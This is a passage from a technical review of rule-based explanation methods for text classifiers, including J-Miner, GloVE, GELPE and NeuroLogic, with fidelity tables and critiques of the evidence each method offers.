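| Spam | 50.0% | 92.3% | 98.3% | 98.0% |
| Sentiment | 56.2% | 62.3% | 84.3% | 81.8% |
| Formality | 51.5% | 78.7% | 95.3% | 94.0% |
| IMDB | 52.2% | 69.8% | 89.5% | 83.3% |
| Toxicity | 57.2% | 61.0% | 90.5% | 89.5% |
| Sarcasm | 54.8% | 66.3% | 75.0% | 69.3% |
| HateXplain | 47.7% | 65.3% | 66.0% | 67.3% |
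| SNIPS-3 | 33.3% | 98.0% | 99.3% | 98.7% |
| SNIPS-7 | 14.0% | 81.7% | 86.3% | 86.5% |

The loss depends heavily on the task. Spam messages and voice commands have distinctive vocabularies, so a few words describe those classifiers well. For toxicity, 16 words do little better than always predicting the most common class. On HateXplain, the two linear rules perform almost equally, and neither describes the classifier well.

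The researchers tried every pair of eligible literal words on the six two-class tasks, and the best pairs averaged 65.8% on new texts. The top two internal variables in J-Miner's ranking averaged 81.1%, so poor word selection does not explain the gap. The advantage also held for larger Qwen models and for Gemma, Llama and Phi models. In all 24 combinations of classifier and task, internal variables scored 11.5 to 35.5 percentage points higher than literal words.

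However, one internal variable can cover many different expressions, so 16 internal variables are not as simple as 16 words. With ten layers and three words per token, a 20-token text yields up to 600 readings, and a variable counts as active if its name appears in any of them. The 3% threshold also removes any literal word found in fewer than 72 of the 2,400 texts used for most tasks. This left only 24 words for sarcasm, whereas the pools of internal candidates ranged from 521 to 6,550. The experiment therefore measures what is lost by using a short list of common words. A list with hundreds of rarer words, or with phrases, might lose less.

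### Names that are not words in the text

J-Miner's rules can be mistaken for surface rules because the variables in their conditions have names such as *click*, *cash*, *happy* and *bad*. On average, a variable's name occurs in the text in only 9.8% of the cases where the variable is active, and for toxicity in only 1.5%.

For the tweet "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the lens returns *amazing* at the token *soooo*, along with *bad* and *worse*. *Amazing* adds to the positive score, but *bad* and *worse* outweigh it, so the rule and the classifier both output "negative". A reader who saw only the list of active variables might conclude that the tweet contained praise.

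*J-Miner* also refitted the rules using only the activations whose names did not occur in the text. Their average fidelity was 88.6%, almost the same as the 88.8% with all activations. Using only the activations whose names did occur in the text gave 63.3%, below the 71.7% for ordinary literal words. Readers therefore cannot apply the printed rules by searching a text for the names.

The names also contribute little to the rules' fidelity. On four tasks, a simpler lens without the averaged matrix reached 90.8%, compared with 89.9% for the Jacobian lens. But only 24 of the simpler lens's 64 variables had complete English words as names, and its other names included fragments such as *erci* and *pekt*. The Jacobian lens had complete words for 63 variables. Sparse autoencoders, additional networks that split hidden states into thousands of features, reached 91.7%, and their features have no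 names.

### Do the internal variables show what the classifier relies on?

On texts the classifier got wrong, J-Miner's rules agreed with it 66.2% of the time, against 50.9% for rules over literal words. This suggests that J-Miner's variables carry information about how the classifier processed each text. In a control experiment, the researchers kept the same variables but refitted their weights to the true labels. The new rules still matched 63.7% of the 281 errors, only seven fewer texts. When the classifier mislabels a text, its internal signals apparently favor the wrong class, so even a rule fitted to correct labels often makes the same error. Agreement on errors is therefore evidence about the signals, but not much evidence about whether the rule combines them as the classifier does.

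The variables may not merely reveal a decision that the classifier has already made, because their signals are available before the answer appears at the end of the prompt. *J-Miner* compared the rules with a direct reading of the class label at the end of the prompt, where the classifier gives its answer. At layer 14, this reading agreed with the final prediction for only 55% to 60% of texts on sentiment, IMDB and toxicity. Rules that used 16 variables from the same layer, read at the tokens of the text, reached 83% to 89%. The signals could still be by-products that the classifier never uses, much as *refund* accompanied *terrible* in the earlier example.

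The paper tests this separately by deleting words. For each text, it takes the active variable that contributes most to the rule's score, finds the words at which the lens read that variable, and predicts which way the classifier's score should move without them. It then deletes those words and compares the effect with that of deleting the same number of random words. In one toxic comment, the lens read *hate* at the words *dark* and *shameless*. Deleting these two words changed the classifier's answer to "non-toxic", but deleting *won* and *best* instead left it unchanged.

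| Task | Predicted direction, chosen words | Predicted direction, random words |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 73.8% | 59.2% |
| Sentiment | 55.6% | 46.8% |
| Formality | 57.0% | 46.4% |
| IMDB | 51.5% | 39.0% |
| Toxicity | 59.4% | 37.9% |
| Sarcasm | 68.4% | 61.7% |

The chosen words did better than random words on every task, by an average of 12.5 points. This is modest evidence of faithfulness. Averaged over the tasks, the classifier's score moved the wrong way, or not at all, in 39% of cases. The test covered only 2,074 of the 3,300 test texts, because some had no active variable or would have lost at least half their words. Random words are also a weak baseline, because many are words like *the*.

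Deleting a word can change several variables at once, so the paper does not claim to isolate the effect of any one. Isolating one would require changing the signal inside the network while leaving the text unchanged.

### Higher fidelity from less accurate states

J-Miner needs the classifier's hidden states for every new text. To remove this requirement, the researchers trained a "text reader", a network with 33 million parameters, to predict from the text alone which of the 16 variables would be active. They then applied the same rule to the text reader's predictions.

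They trained one version of the reader only on the true states of the variables. They trained a second version to reproduce the classifier's outputs as well, although its final answers still came from the rule. The table gives averages over the six two-class tasks. The F-score measures how well the reader recovered the variables.

| Source of the 16 states | Fidelity | F-score for the states |
|---|---|---|
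| The classifier's own hidden states | 88.8% | – |
| Reader trained on the states | 91.1% | 0.686 |
| Reader also trained on the outputs | 93.3% | 0.655 |

The extra training raised fidelity but made the predicted states slightly less accurate. The rule agreed with the classifier more often when it used either reader's states than when it used the true states. The difference was especially large on sarcasm, where fidelity was 75.0% with the true states and 89.3% with those from the second reader, whose F-score for the states was only 0.363.

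This happens because the reader's mistakes usually help. The second reader got an average of about four of the 16 variables wrong per text. Such mistakes change a rule's answer only if they push its score across zero. When they changed the score, they moved it towards the classifier's answer 91% of the time, so they corrected 8.3% of the rule's outputs and made 3.9% wrong. The reader has learned something about the answer itself, and this information reaches the rule through variables that are supposed to describe the evidence.

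For the *Twilight* tweet, the first reader failed to detect *amazing* and activated seven extra negative variables. The rule still gave the correct output, but with a much more negative score. An explanation based on it would list seven reasons that were absent from the classifier's states. A network of the same size, trained to predict the classifier's outputs without variables or rules, reached 92.8%. *J-Miner* found no significant difference between this network and the second reader on any task. Using the rule therefore does not measurably reduce fidelity in this setting, but high fidelity is not evidence that the rule's reasons are the classifier's.

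### Concepts instead of words: GloVE and GELPE

Another way to get beyond literal words is to use concepts as conditions. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, do this for language models that act as judges of other texts, here by deciding whether a prompt is harmful. Their method, GloVE, starts with explanations of single decisions:

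1. A separate language model proposes concepts that favour each possible decision.
2. LIME finds the words that mattered most to the judge.
3. Another language model keeps only the concepts that these words support.

In the paper's example, a judge wrongly flags a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking. The explanation is that the prompt is harmful because of "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", despite the "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry". GloVE then groups similar concepts from many such explanations, gives each group a common label, and checks that the concepts imply the label. This produces global rules in the same "because … despite" form.

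Gajcin and colleagues write that their method verifies that the concepts are enough to change the judge's decision. The published steps do not test this, because they check whether a concept fits words that LIME identifies as important but do not include altering a concept and rerunning the judge.

They compare GloVE with GELPE, which Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues designed for text classifiers in general (*From large language models to small logic programs*, 2024). GELPE also starts from local explanations, but its conditions are the presence or absence of lemmas (the dictionary forms of words) or combinations of lemmas. It fits a decision tree to the model's outputs and turns each path through the tree into a rule. Using lemmas merges *refund* with *refunds*, but not with "money back". The rules also depend on the local explainer, and when Agiollo and colleagues compared seven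 explainers on nine datasets, they found strong disagreement about which words mattered.

The table gives each method's fidelity to two judges, Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard.

| Dataset | Granite: GloVE | Granite: GELPE | LlamaGuard: GloVE | LlamaGuard: GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| BeaverTails | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
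| OpenAIMod | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| XSTest | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

For Granite Guardian, GloVE has higher fidelity than the word-based GELPE on six datasets and ties with it on one. For LlamaGuard, GELPE has higher fidelity on five of the seven, although Gajcin and colleagues conclude that GloVE outperformed its baseline. Some of GELPE's agreement with LlamaGuard is uninformative, however. On XSTest, GELPE's F-score is 0.08, compared with 0.66 for GloVE. If the F-score refers to the harmful class, nearly all of GELPE's agreement there comes from prompts that both it and LlamaGuard classify as harmless.

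Small differences in the table also mean little, because GloVE's own scores changed in a second experiment. Its fidelity to Granite Guardian on OpenAIMod fell from 0.83 to 0.74, and its fidelity to LlamaGuard on SafeRLHF rose from 0.70 to 0.77. The two methods also differ in more than the conditions in their rules, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of using concepts.

Rules over concepts should at least hold up when prompts are paraphrased, and Gajcin and colleagues tested this on 100 prompts from each of five datasets. The accuracy of GloVE's rules never fell by more than 10 points. But a surrogate should change its answers when the model it describes does. Adding unrelated text around the OpenAIMod prompts lowered the accuracy of the judge, Granite Guardian, by 29 points, while the accuracy of the rules rose by four. The two were about equally accurate on the full, unaltered dataset.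 If that was also true of the sample, they must have disagreed on roughly a third of the altered prompts, so the rules described the judge less well after the change.

In a user study, Gajcin et al. split 18 colleagues into two groups, probably of nine each, and showed one group GloVE's rules and the other GELPE's. Participants then predicted the judge's decision on ten XSTest prompts. Those who saw GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time and those who saw GELPE's 58%, a difference that was not significant. Participants rated GloVE's rules as more useful, but these ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness. Gajcin et al. acknowledge that people struggled to understand the rules.

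### NeuroLogic ties neurons to keywords

In NeuroLogic, which Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025) describe in *NEUROLOGIC*, a condition is true when the activity of one neuron reaches a threshold. For each neuron and class, the method chooses the threshold with the highest "purity":

purity = *p*(active | class) + *p*(inactive | other classes)

This equals one plus the difference between the two activation rates, so it ranks neurons in much the same way that J-Miner's gap ranks words. NeuroLogic keeps the 15 best neurons for each class, records which combinations of them are active in that class's texts, and uses a decision tree to shorten the resulting rules.

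Readers cannot interpret such a rule until its neurons are connected to the text. NeuroLogic makes this connection by masking one word at a time. If masking a word switches off a neuron in the rule, the method links the neuron to that word and to its position, such as "near the end" or "after the verb". This directly tests whether the neuron responds to the word, a check that J-Miner's names lack, but not whether the neuron affects the final prediction.

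Geng and colleagues applied NeuroLogic to DistilBERT, a small language model trained to sort tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. Rules from the first of its six layers were correct for only 38.9% of tweets, and their keywords for sadness were mostly words like *the*, *of* and *when*. Rules from the last layer were correct for 80.58%, and their keywords included *sad*, *lost*, *depression* and *nightmare*. The rules paired *sad* with four different positions, so where it appears in a tweet probably matters little.

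The model's own accuracy was 80.59%, but this near-match does not measure fidelity, because two classifiers that each misclassify about 19.4% of tweets could disagree on almost 39% of them. The rules for the last layer also used 114 combinations of conditions for the four emotions, which is hard to read even with keywords attached.

Keywords lose much of what the neurons capture. For sadness, NeuroLogic's keywords reached an F-score of 0.499, which is higher than the 0.297 of EmoLex, a general dictionary of emotional words, but still far too low for a good detector of sad tweets. Some links may also reflect quirks of the dataset. Three of the strongest links for joy in the first layer involve *ly* and *musically*, each with exactly 27 cases, which suggests that many users posted the same message.

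### What users give up for richer conditions

The four methods need different kinds of access, and their conditions are not equally easy to check.

| Method | When a condition is true | What it needs from the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| GELPE | The text contains a lemma or lacks it | Outputs, plus internals for some local explainers |
| GloVE | The text expresses a concept | Outputs |
| J-Miner | The lens reads a certain word from a hidden state | Hidden states |
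| NeuroLogic | A neuron's activity reaches a threshold | Neuron activity |

J-Miner and NeuroLogic need a classifier's hidden states, so they cannot explain a classifier when the company offering it exposes only its outputs. J-Miner's text reader has the same limitation because training it also requires hidden states. The rules apply to only one trained version of a classifier, so an analyst has to extract them again after retraining.

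GloVE doesn't need access to internal features, but it relies on other language models to propose, check and label its concepts. Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that these models' biases can enter the rules. People and models may also disagree about whether a prompt has a "fictional context", whereas anyone can check whether it contains the word *weapon*.

The main danger with J-Miner is that its conditions look easier to understand than they are. "NOT *bad*" means that *bad* was not among the lens's top three words at any token and layer. The text may still be unfavourable, or even contain the word *bad*. Similarly, someone whose comment a filter removed because of *hate* may never have used that word. The explanation would be more useful if it also listed the words in the comment where the lens produced *hate*, which were *dark* and *shameless* in the earlier example, so that the writer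 could change them and run the filter again.
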